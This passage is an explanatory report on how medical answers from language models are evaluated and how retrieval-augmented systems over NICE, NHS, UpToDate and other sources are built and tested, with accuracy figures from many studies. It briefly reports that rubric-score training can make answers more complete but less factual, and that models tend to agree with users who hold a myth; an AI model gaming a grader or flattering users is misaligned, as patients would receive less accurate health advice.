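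Physicians' feedback can help a developer judge which model is better, or it can change a model's weights through further training. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the best ones more probable. Such training can teach a model to ask about a child's age or to recommend urgent care sooner, but it does not attach sources to what the model learned earlier.

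Farrow and colleagues cite two projects in which training on rubric scores improved results on HealthBench. They also cite a study in which such training made answers more complete but less factual. This risk is predictable because an answer that covers more points can meet more criteria, and an error that no criterion addresses does not lower the score.

In June 2026, OpenAI described a much larger operation than HealthBench. Its network of physicians covers 60 countries, 49 languages and 26 specialties, and one of them reviews a new response every few minutes. They look for missing context, excessive confidence and failures to send people to a doctor. OpenAI also runs automated monitors on real health conversations. The share of responses with at least one possible factual error fell by 71% in two months, but OpenAI gives no starting rate, so the figure doesn't show how common errors are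 now.

The physicians have reviewed about 700,000 responses, less than 0.1 percent of the number of health messages in a single week. The table compares this kind of checking with the approval of a page on the NHS website.

| | Page on the NHS website | Answer from a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| What clinicians check | Every page, before publication | A sample of responses to example questions |
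| The standard | Accurate, clinically safe and in line with the evidence | Criteria written by physicians, often for one conversation |
| Who decides | Clinicians on the internal team must approve the text | Physicians advise, a model does much of the grading and the company decides what to release |
| If something is wrong | Staff can correct the sentence | The developer can train the model further, with effects on other answers that are hard to predict |
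| What the reader can see | The institution's name and a publication date | The company's name, and no sign of whether anyone tested a similar question |

Unlike page sign-off, sampling tests how the model responds to a worried or confused person whose question has missing details and mistakes. It also lets the developer measure an error rate.

### How good the answers are

The most quoted recent figure comes from an audit in BMJ Open. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, and experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic (30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly"). PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists the models as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2. If that list is right, the ChatGPT model was more than two years old at the time.

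Tiller and colleagues chose subjects full of misinformation and worded their questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were replies to open-ended questions, many of which asked for a list. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. This may be partly because health agencies have repeated their rebuttals of vaccine myths for decades, while much writing about diets and supplements is meant to sell them.

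Güvercin, Koçak and Aytekin (2026) got much better results when they tested only vaccine questions. For *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy*, they asked the free version of ChatGPT-4o 20 common questions on 4 August 2025. Nine specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10. The averages were 8.9 for scientific accuracy and 9.4 for understandability, but 4.5 for source attribution, meaning whether the answer referred to reliable sources or organisations.

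A low score is expected when a model answers from its weights, but the researchers never asked for sources, so the score reflects only what ChatGPT included unprompted. The specialists also disagreed a lot about how to score this criterion. The lowest-rated answer overall was about live vaccines in pregnancy, where good advice depends on the vaccine and the patient.

Models tend to agree with the people they talk to, so users who already believe a myth might get worse answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (Reis, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 11 myths. In one version of each question, the user claimed that experts agreed with the myth and asked for evidence. Two medical experts judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. The researchers work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines, and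 they date their test to July 2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Germany's public health institute had already published the myths with rebuttals, so the right answers were probably well represented in the training text.

Easier questions are only part of the explanation, because chatbots have also done badly on ordinary ones. The rosacea paper summarises a study by Draelos and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o and chatbots from Google, Meta and Anthropic on patients' requests for advice. Depending on the chatbot, 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe.

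Newer models seem to do better. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports how four chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5, a 2026 model, answered 11 questions about a wrist injury. ChatGPT and Perplexity made no errors, while Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made an inaccurate or misleading statement in four of their 11 answers. None of the advice was potentially harmful. The sample is small, though, and a chatbot that gets one answer in five wrong would still have about a 9% chance of getting all 11 right. Perplexity also searches the web, so its result is weak evidence of how well a model answers from its weights.

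The studies' results also differ because they judge answers by different standards. Tiller and colleagues counted an answer as problematic if it was misleading or seriously incomplete, while Reis and colleagues mainly tested whether it rejected the myth. HealthBench uses a rubric and measures the share of available points earned, so a score of 50% does not mean that half of what the model wrote was false.

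Comparing models with doctors on the same questions avoids some of these problems. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has 525 conversations based on clinicians' questions, including many chosen because models found them hard. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 out of 100 and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. In OpenAI's June comparison of 3,500 responses, a separate panel of physicians also found fewer failures in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in physicians' answers. The model missed fewer warning signs, for example, and was less likely to ignore what care was available locally. OpenAI designed and ran both tests, so independent replication would be valuable.

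Outside researchers later tested newer models on HealthBench Professional in *InclusionMed* (November 2026). GPT-6 Astra beat the physicians' overall score in every specialty listed, with scores from 56.5 in paediatrics to 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology. The ten strongest models did best on communicating with patients, with a median score of 69.1. Their medians were much lower on safety and ethics (48.8) and on medical calculations, such as working out a dose (47.0).

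These questions come from clinicians, who know which details matter. InclusionMed's researchers considered 388 benchmarks and included none designed mainly for patients and the public. They dropped the original HealthBench, which does contain patients' questions, because it no longer separated the models well enough.

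## How a model answers from retrieved documents

When a model answers from retrieved documents, software splits an institution's page into pieces and selects a few, and the model rewords them for the reader. Each step can lose something the institution included on purpose.

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) explain how they built and tested a system that answers questions from NICE guidelines.

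### Choosing the corpus

In July 2025, Lewis and colleagues downloaded 2,164 documents from NICE and kept the 300 longest and most general guidelines. They left out the appraisals that NICE carries out before the health service adopts a new medicine, so a question about such a medicine may have no answer in the corpus, however good the search is. Licences also limit which documents a developer can use. NICE requires anyone who uses AI on its content to get a licence and take the content through its data feed. That feed doesn't include the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines, so a developer who wants it needs a separate agreement.

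The narrowest kind of corpus comes from one guideline body, and answers drawn from it are the easiest to trace. Google Cloud and the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), a doctors' organisation that writes cancer guidelines, launched a product that uses such a corpus, the ASCO Guidelines Assistant (Google Cloud, 2025). It answers only from ASCO's guidelines and tells users when the guidelines contain no answer, according to The ASCO Post's *How the AI-Powered ASCO Guidelines Assistant Is Improving Clinical Decision-Making*. A patient with both cancer and kidney disease may well need advice from outside those guidelines.

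Licensed medical libraries cover much more. Wolters Kluwer (2025), which publishes the doctors' reference work UpToDate, announced a chatbot for it in September 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's product page, *UpToDate Expert AI*, the answers draw only on UpToDate and link to its articles. UpToDate's editors have already compared the guidelines and trials on each topic, which saves the model a hard task. But most articles require a subscription, so a patient who follows a link may not be able to read the source.

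Official government pages are free to read and describe what a country's own health service offers. Developers can build chatbots with the NHS Website Content API, a data feed that anyone may use if they accept the terms and credit the NHS, according to NHS Digital. They can also use the *GOV.UK Content API*, which supplies live UK government pages and metadata such as page titles. NHS pages don't list their sources, so a reader who follows a link to one can check the advice but not the evidence behind it.

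The open web is the largest corpus and often the most current, but nobody vets it as a whole. Google researchers tested how well the company's Gemini models answer from Google Search results (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*). They generated patient cases from BMJ Best Practice, a clinical library with American and international editions, and measured how often the models' plans followed it. For cases where the editions differ, web search raised adherence to the international edition by 4.2 percentage points on average, while supplying that edition directly raised it by 18.9 points. A web search can miss a recent revision, or return it alongside older and American pages.

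Developers who combine sources in one corpus create the same competition among them. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes a system that indexes 14 textbooks together with 109 American and European guidelines and consensus documents from 2012 to 2024. A search can return advice from different continents or different decades on the same heart condition. A large source can also crowd out a small one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this in *From Retrieval to Generation* by taking the same number of passages from each source before choosing the best ones overall.

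### Cutting documents into passages

The NICE guidelines average 9,611 words. Many current models could process a whole guideline, but most of it covers patients and stages of treatment that aren't relevant to the question. All seven models that Bergamaschi and colleagues tested did better when given a condensed excerpt than when given the full article about the right condition.

The simplest way to divide a document into passages is to cut it every few hundred characters, wherever that falls. *From PDF to Evidence* (Lin and Du, 2026) explains that this can separate a dose in a dosing table from its column heading, so a passage might contain "10 mg" without the drug or the age group. Lin and Du instead made each table row a passage and attached its headings. For questions about tables, their search placed the right part of the document among its first five results 75% of the time, against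 51% when each element stood alone. Their method did worse on questions about ordinary text (44% against 54%) because it bundled several paragraphs together.

How the source text is cut into passages can by itself change the quality of the answers. In *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models*, Gomez-Cabello, Prabha and colleagues (2025) at the Mayo Clinic compared four versions of a system for questions after nose surgery that differed only in how they cut the text. Accuracy was 87% when the cuts followed changes of topic and each passage had a short heading, and 50% with passages of fixed length. The study used only 30 questions and an old model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, so a current model might cope better with bad cuts. But if a condition is missing from the passages, any model would have to guess it or supply it from its weights.

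Lewis and colleagues divided the NICE guidelines into sections at their headings. They split any section above 600 tokens at a natural break, repeating 50 tokens on both sides of the cut, and merged sections below 200 tokens with their neighbours. This produced 10,195 passages.

Even sensible cuts can separate advice from its conditions. If a cut in NICE's advice for under-16s falls after the words "consider a trial of daily antibiotics", the passage leaves out the need to get specialist advice and try other measures first. If the heading is missing too, a reader can't tell that the advice is for children.

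Institutions can decide where their own pages can safely be cut. The NHS website team has divided its pages into modules and marked which can stand alone, according to OTJ Online's *NHS Website Clinical Content Modularised for Better Syndication*. The team had done this for 250 popular topics when NHS Digital published *An update on NHS website modularised content*. Publishers who reuse the content should always keep certain sections whole and unedited, such as a list of symptoms. This rule is sensible because half a list of warning signs could reassure someone whose symptom is in the other half. A chatbot that retrieves the full list can still break the rule by summarising it.

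### Labelling passages and building the index

Before cutting documents into passages, developers usually clean the text, which can remove information about where it came from. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* describes a system built on StatPearls, a medical reference database. Its developers deleted credits, publishing details and reference lists from 9,559 files but kept a link to each original page. A persistent reader can follow the link to the trials, but the model never receives them. Careful preparation can also preserve information. For *From Guidelines to Real-Time Conversation*, which covers a European hepatitis C guideline, researchers manually rewrote graphical tables of drug interactions as text so that a search could find them.

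The index is the searchable store of passages, and it can hold metadata about each one. A filter can use the metadata to exclude passages before the search, such as those from another country. The metadata can also go into the prompt as a label on the passage, so the model can mention the date or grade.

| Detail | How a passage loses it | What keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The age group appears only in the title or a heading | A copy of the headings in each passage, and a field for the age group |
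| Strength and certainty | The grade is in another column or sentence | One passage per recommendation, with a field for each grade |
| Review date | The date appears once on the whole page | Fields for publication and last review, and a mark on superseded editions |
| Country | Only the publisher's name reveals it | A field for the country, and a filter set to the reader's own |
| Basis | The reference list is in a separate section, or cleaning removed it | A link to the exact section of the source |

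When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave models a superseded edition of a document, or the edition for the wrong region, every model did worse than with no document. Readers may not notice this kind of error. On international cases, some models referred to 999 calls and NHS pathways, as a British doctor would, but applied criteria more typical of the United States.

Labels also make passages easier to find. When Lin and Du removed the headings and table titles from their index, a keyword search found the right page in its first five results for 77% of questions, down from 81%. *META-RAG* (2025) presents a system that uses metadata to score studies, giving each one 1 to 7 points for its type and more for recent publication. That would rank a new systematic review above an old one even if the new one covers adults and the question is about a child.

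A filter depends on the information the system has about the person asking. If a parent doesn't mention a child's age or which country they live in, the software has to ask, guess or search everything, and a wrong guess excludes the right page. Someone also has to fill in the fields that the filter uses for each page, and developers now often have software infer them from the text. The institution that publishes the page already knows what belongs in those fields, and NICE's plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, includes work on storing guidance as structured, machine-readable components.

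### Matching the question to passages

Keyword search usually ranks passages with a formula called BM25, which adds up a score for every word of the question that occurs in a passage. Rare words count for more. If "methenamine" occurred in 5 of the 10,195 NICE passages and "children" in 3,000, "methenamine" would count about six times as much. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With the settings that Lewis and colleagues used, five mentions in a passage of average length count about twice as much as one. BM25 also adjusts for length, so that long passages don't rank higher just because they contain more words. It can miss relevant passages that use different words from the question. For example, a parent might write "keeps getting water infections", which shares no words with "recurrent urinary tract infection" except perhaps "infection".

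Embedding search compares meanings. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in the NICE system), and has learned to give texts on similar subjects similar vectors. It does the same to the question. The system then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, using cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p the passage's, q · p is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |q| and |p| are their lengths. For example, if vectors have two numbers and length 1, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage at (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A passage at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6 to the same question. The NICE system scales all vectors to length 1, so it can skip the division.

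A passage with a high similarity score is about the right subject, but its advice may not apply. Lewis and colleagues give an example in which someone asks about dissolving a deep vein clot through a catheter when the patient has had symptoms for a month. The best match, at 0.95, is NICE's advice to consider this treatment for symptoms lasting less than 14 days. That is the right passage to retrieve, but a model that misses the 14-day limit will give the wrong answer. Cosine similarity also doesn't account for a document's age. The four versions of the Cochrane review on children's antibiotics have the same title and very similar wording, so they would score almost the same.

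Lewis and colleagues tested the search on 7,901 questions. Embeddings put the right passage first for 71.8% and BM25 for 48.2%. But another model had written each question from the passage the search was meant to find, so the questions were probably clearer and closer to NICE's wording than a patient's. Vague questions are much harder to match to the right source. Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five articles by title from 354. Its choices included the right one in 97.3% of cases about treatment, where the condition was usually known, but in only 56.1% of cases where the diagnosis was still open. Many patients are in that position, because they have a symptom and want to know what is causing it.

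### Merging and reranking

Keyword and embedding scores are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. Rank fusion uses each passage's position in the two lists instead. The NICE system gives embeddings five times the weight of keywords:

score = 5 / (40 + embedding rank) + 1 / (40 + keyword rank)

The constant 40 keeps first place from counting too much. It makes first place worth about 2% more than second, instead of twice as much. Suppose a doctor asks about antibiotics for a child with recurrent infections, and the two searches rank two NICE passages as follows.

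| Passage | Embedding rank | Keyword rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice after a first infection | 1 | 20 | 5/41 + 1/60 = 0.1386 |
| Advice on recurrent infections | 3 | 1 | 5/43 + 1/41 = 0.1407 |

The passage on recurrent infections ranks first overall because the word "recurrent" put it at the top of the keyword list. If it had ranked fifth or lower on that list, the model would have received the wrong advice first.

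In the NICE tests, the merged list put the right passage first for 69.9% of questions, slightly fewer than embeddings alone. But merging improved the lowest position of any right passage from 251st to 185th.

Reranking helped more. A reranker is a model that reads the question and one passage together and scores how well the passage answers the question. Embedding search compresses the two separately, which is faster but cruder. Running a reranker on all 10,195 passages for every question would take too much computation, so Lewis and colleagues ran it on the top 15. The right passage then came first for 81.0% of questions and was in the top ten for 99.1%. The reranker can't help if the earlier searches rank the right passage below 15th.

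Some systems also discard passages that seem unhelpful. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) describes a small model trained to do this on 3,200 expert-labelled examples. It scored 0.623, where 1 means keeping every useful passage and no others, while GPT-4o without that training scored 0.442. If the filter removes every passage, the system answers from its language model's weights, and the answer will look like any other unless the product labels it.

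### From prompt to cited answer

The prompt contains instructions, the chosen passages and the question. Lewis and colleagues gave their models ten passages and told them to use nothing else, to reproduce relevant tables, and to keep any links. If the passages held nothing relevant, the model was to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found." Lewis and colleagues didn't test whether the models reliably give this reply when they should. A model that should refuse may instead answer from its weights or from a passage on a related condition.

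Instructions reduce a model's use of outside knowledge but can't prevent it. The makers of UpToDate Expert AI also tell their model to use only UpToDate's text. In *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care*, Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues checked 15,681 claims in its answers and found that 608, or 3.9%, may have come from the model's own knowledge. Their test wrongly flags 1% to 4% of claims, so the real share could be close to zero. Some of the outside knowledge was correct and useful, such as the meaning of an unusual abbreviation.

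Citations can come from the model or from the index. A model that copies a link from a passage as it writes may copy it wrongly. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) presents a system that reports on diabetes risk and gives each recommendation the source, section and page stored with the passage it came from. Statements without a supporting passage appear as general guidance with no citation. This prevents invented references, though a real reference can still be attached to a claim it doesn't support.

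### What a faithfulness score measures

Lewis and colleagues tested the finished system on 70 question-and-answer pairs they had taken from the NICE guidelines. One of their measures was faithfulness, the share of statements in an answer that follow from a given text. GPT-4.1-Mini split each answer into statements and judged each one. Without retrieval, o4-mini scored 0.348 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.596. With ten retrieved passages, they scored 0.995 and 0.993.

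These gains greatly overstate any improvement in accuracy, because the measure favours a system that has been given the text. A model with the passages can score close to 1 by rewording them, while a model without them has to match a text it hasn't seen. If it writes ten true statements about thyroid tests and only four are in the NICE passage, it scores 0.4. A wrong answer can even score higher than a correct one. Measured against the outdated 2006 Cochrane abstract, an answer that repeated it would get a perfect faithfulness score, while one that gave the 2019 result would score badly.

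The study has a partial control for this. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.589 from its weights and 0.883 when it could search NICE's website, which suggests that much of the gain comes from having access to NICE's wording. The same caution applies to the BMJ Best Practice results, because Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied the text they had used to write the grading criteria.

The 0.995 score also doesn't show what kinds of mistake remain. Only three of the 70 answers lost any marks. One lost them because the grading model misread the layout of a guideline. In another, o4-mini presented advice to monitor the kidneys after an operation as something to plan beforehand. The third was about mirror therapy, in which stroke patients exercise while watching a reflection of their stronger limb. NICE advises clinicians to "consider" it, but o4-mini wrote "offer", which is NICE's word for a strong recommendation.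 This strengthened the advice and lowered the average score by about 0.001.

Omissions don't lower the faithfulness score. Seven NHS clinicians graded the answers to the same 70 questions and on average judged three of o4-mini's answers and one of GPT-4.1's unsafe, even though o4-mini had a slightly higher faithfulness score. Most of the unsafe answers left out something important, such as some of the criteria for cancer screening. The clinicians put accuracy at 96.6% for o4-mini and 98.7% for GPT-4.1, but they didn't grade any answers written without retrieval, so the study can't show how much retrieval improved accuracy.

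### Retrieving after the answer

A system can also write an answer first and then check it against retrieved documents. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested this on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from its weights. GPT-4.1-mini then split each answer into single claims and compared each claim about the guidelines with five retrieved passages. If a passage contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, up to three times.

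The researchers typed in the tables and figures by hand, checked them against the originals, and extracted the ordinary text with software. The resulting 627 records have separate fields for the class of each recommendation (how strongly the society advises it) and the level of evidence, which let the researchers compare ways of searching. With one passage per record, the checker caught 42 of 59 confirmed errors in three runs. It caught the same number when they split the tables into single recommendations, and 47 when they also added filters for the right guideline and section. The gain is modest, and the filters relied on knowing the section from which the researchers had written each question, information a patient couldn't supply.

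The 59 errors show which details a model tends to get wrong when it answers from its weights. In 25 cases a number was wrong, such as a threshold or dose. In 28, the model changed the strength, logic or grade of a recommendation, or the group of patients it covers. In the other six, the model cited a part of the guideline that didn't contain the claim. Software can lose the same details when it cuts a page into passages, and a corpus without them can't be used to correct the model.

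The checker was often wrong as well. Of the 606 claims it rejected, 284 were real errors, 235 agreed with the guideline, 50 were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different edition. Wrongly rejecting a claim can do harm, because the model then rewrites a correct sentence. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, but they counted only errors that the checker had flagged. An internist who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 across the experiment's 1,920 answers. One of the five wrong claims presented a class IIa recommendation, which the society words as "should be considered",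 as class I, its strongest. Masimov and colleagues think a simple check comparing numbers and recommendation verbs with the retrieved passage would have caught four of the five.

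## Whether retrieval improves medical answers

Developers add retrieval hoping that a model will make fewer mistakes with the right document in its prompt. The first large test seemed to support this, but later tests have often found small gains, and strong models sometimes do worse with retrieved passages.

### The first benchmark

In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested six models on MIRAGE, a benchmark they assembled from 7,663 multiple-choice questions. The models answered with and without passages from research abstracts, textbooks, a clinical reference work and Wikipedia. Retrieval raised every model's average score. GPT-3.5 gained most, from 60.7% to 71.6%, a relative improvement of 18% that researchers still quote.

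The average combines two kinds of question with very different results. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on each of the five sets.

| Question set | Questions | From weights | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med (exams) | 1,089 | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| MedQA-US (exams) | 1,273 | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| MedMCQA (exams) | 4,183 | 69.9% | 66.7% |
| PubMedQA (research papers) | 500 | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| BioASQ (research papers) | 618 | 84.3% | 92.6% |

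With retrieval, GPT-4's average accuracy rose from 73.4% to 80.0% when Xiong and colleagues gave all five question sets equal weight. But its accuracy fell on all three exam sets, which contain 85% of the questions. If every question counts equally, its accuracy rises only from 74.2% to 74.6%.

The large gains came from questions about what research papers found. The PubMedQA questions are based on abstracts in PubMed, the US database of medical research, and the corpus contained 23.9 million of those abstracts, so a good search could often find the study behind a question. Without retrieval, a model has to guess the result of a study that may not have been in its training data, and GPT-4 scored 39.6%, not much better than chance on questions with three options.

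### Better references, slightly worse answers

Patients' questions are rarely multiple-choice. Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024) tested full written answers to 100 questions from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's public forum, Ask An Ophthalmologist, in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*. GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, once from its weights and once with ten documents from a collection of about 70,000, mostly abstracts from eye journals.

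Retrieval cut the share of references that didn't exist from 45.3% to 18.8% and raised the share that were correct in every detail from 20.6% to 54.5%. Ten medical students and doctors rated the answers to 30 of the questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which answers used retrieval. Retrieval raised the average score for evidence attribution, meaning how well the references supported the answer, from 1.85 to 2.49, but lowered the average for accuracy from 3.52 to 3.23. Completeness scores also fell, though that drop could be due to chance.

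In one case, retrieval clearly helped. Someone with suspected glaucoma asked about LASIK, a laser operation to correct eyesight. Answering from its weights alone, GPT-3.5 advised against the surgery and cited studies that don't exist. When given documents, it correctly answered that surgery may be possible but that the person should discuss the risks first.

Retrieval's effect on accuracy varied by subject. Accuracy fell by half a point for cataracts, the subject on which GPT-3.5 did best without retrieval, and rose slightly for diseases of the retina, on which it did worst. Each subject had only ten questions, so this pattern could be due to chance, but later research found a similar one across models.

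### Following ten facts through an answer

These studies compare finished answers, so they can't show where a useful fact got lost. The Yale-led *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, whose passage filter came up earlier, examined each stage of the process separately. It used 200 questions, half from real patients on an online consultation service and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each question with and without retrieval.

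Each question had a list of essential facts taken from an expert's answer, with 1,924 facts across all the questions. Nine medical students compared every retrieved passage with every fact on the question's list and worked out which passages the models had cited. Nine residents and fellows, who didn't know which answers had used retrieval, judged whether the statements in them were true and whether any essential facts were missing. The two groups made 80,482 judgements in total. The researchers built their retrieval system from components that were common in 35 published studies, so other systems probably have the same faults.

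The search returned 16 passages per question, and only 21.8% of them contained any of the essential facts. For 31% of the questions, none did. For patients' questions, 28.1% of passages were relevant, compared with 15.5% for exam questions. An exam question typically describes a patient and leaves the reader to work out the disease, so a search for text that resembles the question can easily miss the relevant passages.

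The average question had about ten essential facts, and the 16 passages contained about four of them. GPT-4o cited only half of the useful passages, so the ones it cited contained about three. Its answer still covered about six of the ten, much the same as without retrieval. More than half of the facts in the answer were in none of the passages, so they must have come from the weights. Readers who see five references at the end of such an answer would probably assume that most of it came from them.

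GPT-4o's answers were also less accurate with retrieval. The share with no false statements fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, while Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. This measure is strict, because answers averaged about 20 checkable statements and a single false one failed the whole answer. The share of GPT-4o's individual statements that were true fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The six-point drop in fully accurate answers was 12 answers out of 200, and annotators agreed only moderately about what was false, so it is better evidence that retrieval didn't help than that it did harm.

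The annotations suggest that retrieved passages can make an answer worse, for instance when the model repeats something irrelevant. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but that was only the dose used in a study it cited, which hadn't examined safety. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included them in its answer.

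Retrieval can also make the model leave out things it would otherwise have mentioned. When the search missed an essential fact, Llama's answers covered it 39.4% of the time, against 46.7% for the same facts without retrieval. A model with passages in its prompt tends to write about what they contain. This kind of error is hard for a patient to notice because nothing in the answer is wrong.

### Two repairs

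The researchers then tried to improve the search and reduce the use of irrelevant passages. For the search, they used query reformulation, in which the model first answers from its weights and the system searches with that answer and its reasoning instead of the original question. If the answer names a suspected disease, the search can find passages about it. For irrelevant passages, they used their filter trained on the experts' judgements, which checks the top 256 passages and keeps up to 32.

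They tested the repaired system on 2,374 new questions from five medical multiple-choice datasets. The table lists the nine models in order of accuracy from weights alone.

| Model | From weights | Conventional retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
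| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Repaired retrieval beat conventional retrieval for every model. Compared with answering from weights alone, it helped the weakest model most and didn't help the two strongest. GPT-5.4 scored 2.6 points lower with conventional retrieval than from weights, and 1.0 point lower with repaired retrieval, a gap small enough to be chance. On 1,278 case challenges from the JAMA medical journals, it scored 85.4% from weights, 80.4% with conventional retrieval and 84.4% with repaired retrieval.

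Filtering alone added 3.9 points to the score Llama-3.1-8B got from its weights, query reformulation alone added 4.8, and the two together added 6.6. But reformulation depends on the model's first guess. In one case, the model first suspected that a sick child had parvovirus, a common childhood infection, so the system searched for evidence about that. The child had ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks, and the search found nothing about it.

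The gains for small models were larger on real hospital records, which aren't public and so can't have been in the models' training text. Given the notes of 2,019 dermatology consultations, Llama-3.1-8B with repaired retrieval put a documented diagnosis first in 54.7% of cases, 10.5 percentage points more than without retrieval. The researchers could not test GPT-5.4 on these records because hospital rules required the data to stay on approved computers. When dermatologists reviewed 40 of the cases, they found that Llama had missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, whether it used no retrieval, conventional retrieval or repaired retrieval.

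### Other models and other questions

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tried more combinations but with less detailed checking. They tested five open models, with 7 to 72 billion weights, on questions from ten datasets, using four search methods on each of four corpora. Improvements over no retrieval were inconsistent and typically within one or two points. Changing the model made a much bigger difference than changing the search method or corpus.

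On multiple-choice exams, retrieval lowered the average scores of the three smaller models with every corpus. Mistral-7B fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the corpus. On questions with written answers, the best average gain was 1.2 points out of 100. The main score for those answers was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording follows a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words gets little credit. No model averaged as much as 15 points with or without retrieval, so the test may have missed real improvements in content.

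One of the corpora was Yahoo Answers, a site where anyone could reply to a question. On the exams, its passages helped or hurt about as much as PubMed abstracts did. The two sources would likely have differed more if the models had relied heavily on the passages, so the models probably answered mostly from their weights.

In *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*, Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on ordinary people's questions about diabetes, digestion and kidney disease, with and without retrieving material from the US institute responsible for those conditions. The models consistently gave better answers without retrieval, on both automated scores and qualitative assessments. However, only 15% of the top five retrieved passages were relevant, less than one per question on average, so the study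 is better evidence about poor retrieval than about what good retrieval could do.

Retrieval helped much more with rare cases. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from case reports, in which doctors describe an unusual patient. They chose recent, rarely cited reports and used language models to turn them into questions about what a doctor should do when the standard options have run out. They also changed details such as the patient's age so that the questions wouldn't match the reports exactly. Physicians rated the questions, and the researchers kept the 639 that scored well.

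GPT-5.2 answered 56.0% of questions correctly from its weights alone. Its accuracy rose to as much as about 82% when it was given the best matches from a collection of 53,617 case reports. MedGemma, a model adapted to medicine, scored only 37.1% without retrieval and also improved considerably with it.

These gains are real but somewhat larger than a doctor should expect in practice, because the collection always contained the report from which the researchers had written the question. A doctor with an unusual patient can't be sure that the collection includes a similar case. The benchmark also treats what one team did for one patient as the correct answer, although a case report is weak evidence that the treatment worked.

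Even when the researchers supplied the exact report behind each question, the models still made many errors. Over 40% of GPT-5.2's errors came from doing something other than what the question asked, such as adding treatments to the one in the report. A doctor might accept some of those longer answers, but a patient could have trouble telling which treatment the evidence supports.

### Why the results differ

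Most of these results make sense if one asks how many wrong answers retrieval can fix and how many right ones it can spoil. Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly from its weights. Retrieval fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. The change in accuracy is then

gain = f × (1 − p) − s × p

If a retrieval system fixes 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, a model that starts at 55% accuracy gains 9 points and loses 2.75, a net gain of 6.25. A model that starts at 85% gains only 3 points and loses 4.25, a net loss of 1.25. The break-even starting accuracy is 80%. These rates are made up, and in practice they would differ between models, but the results are close to those of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4 with repaired retrieval on the JAMA cases.

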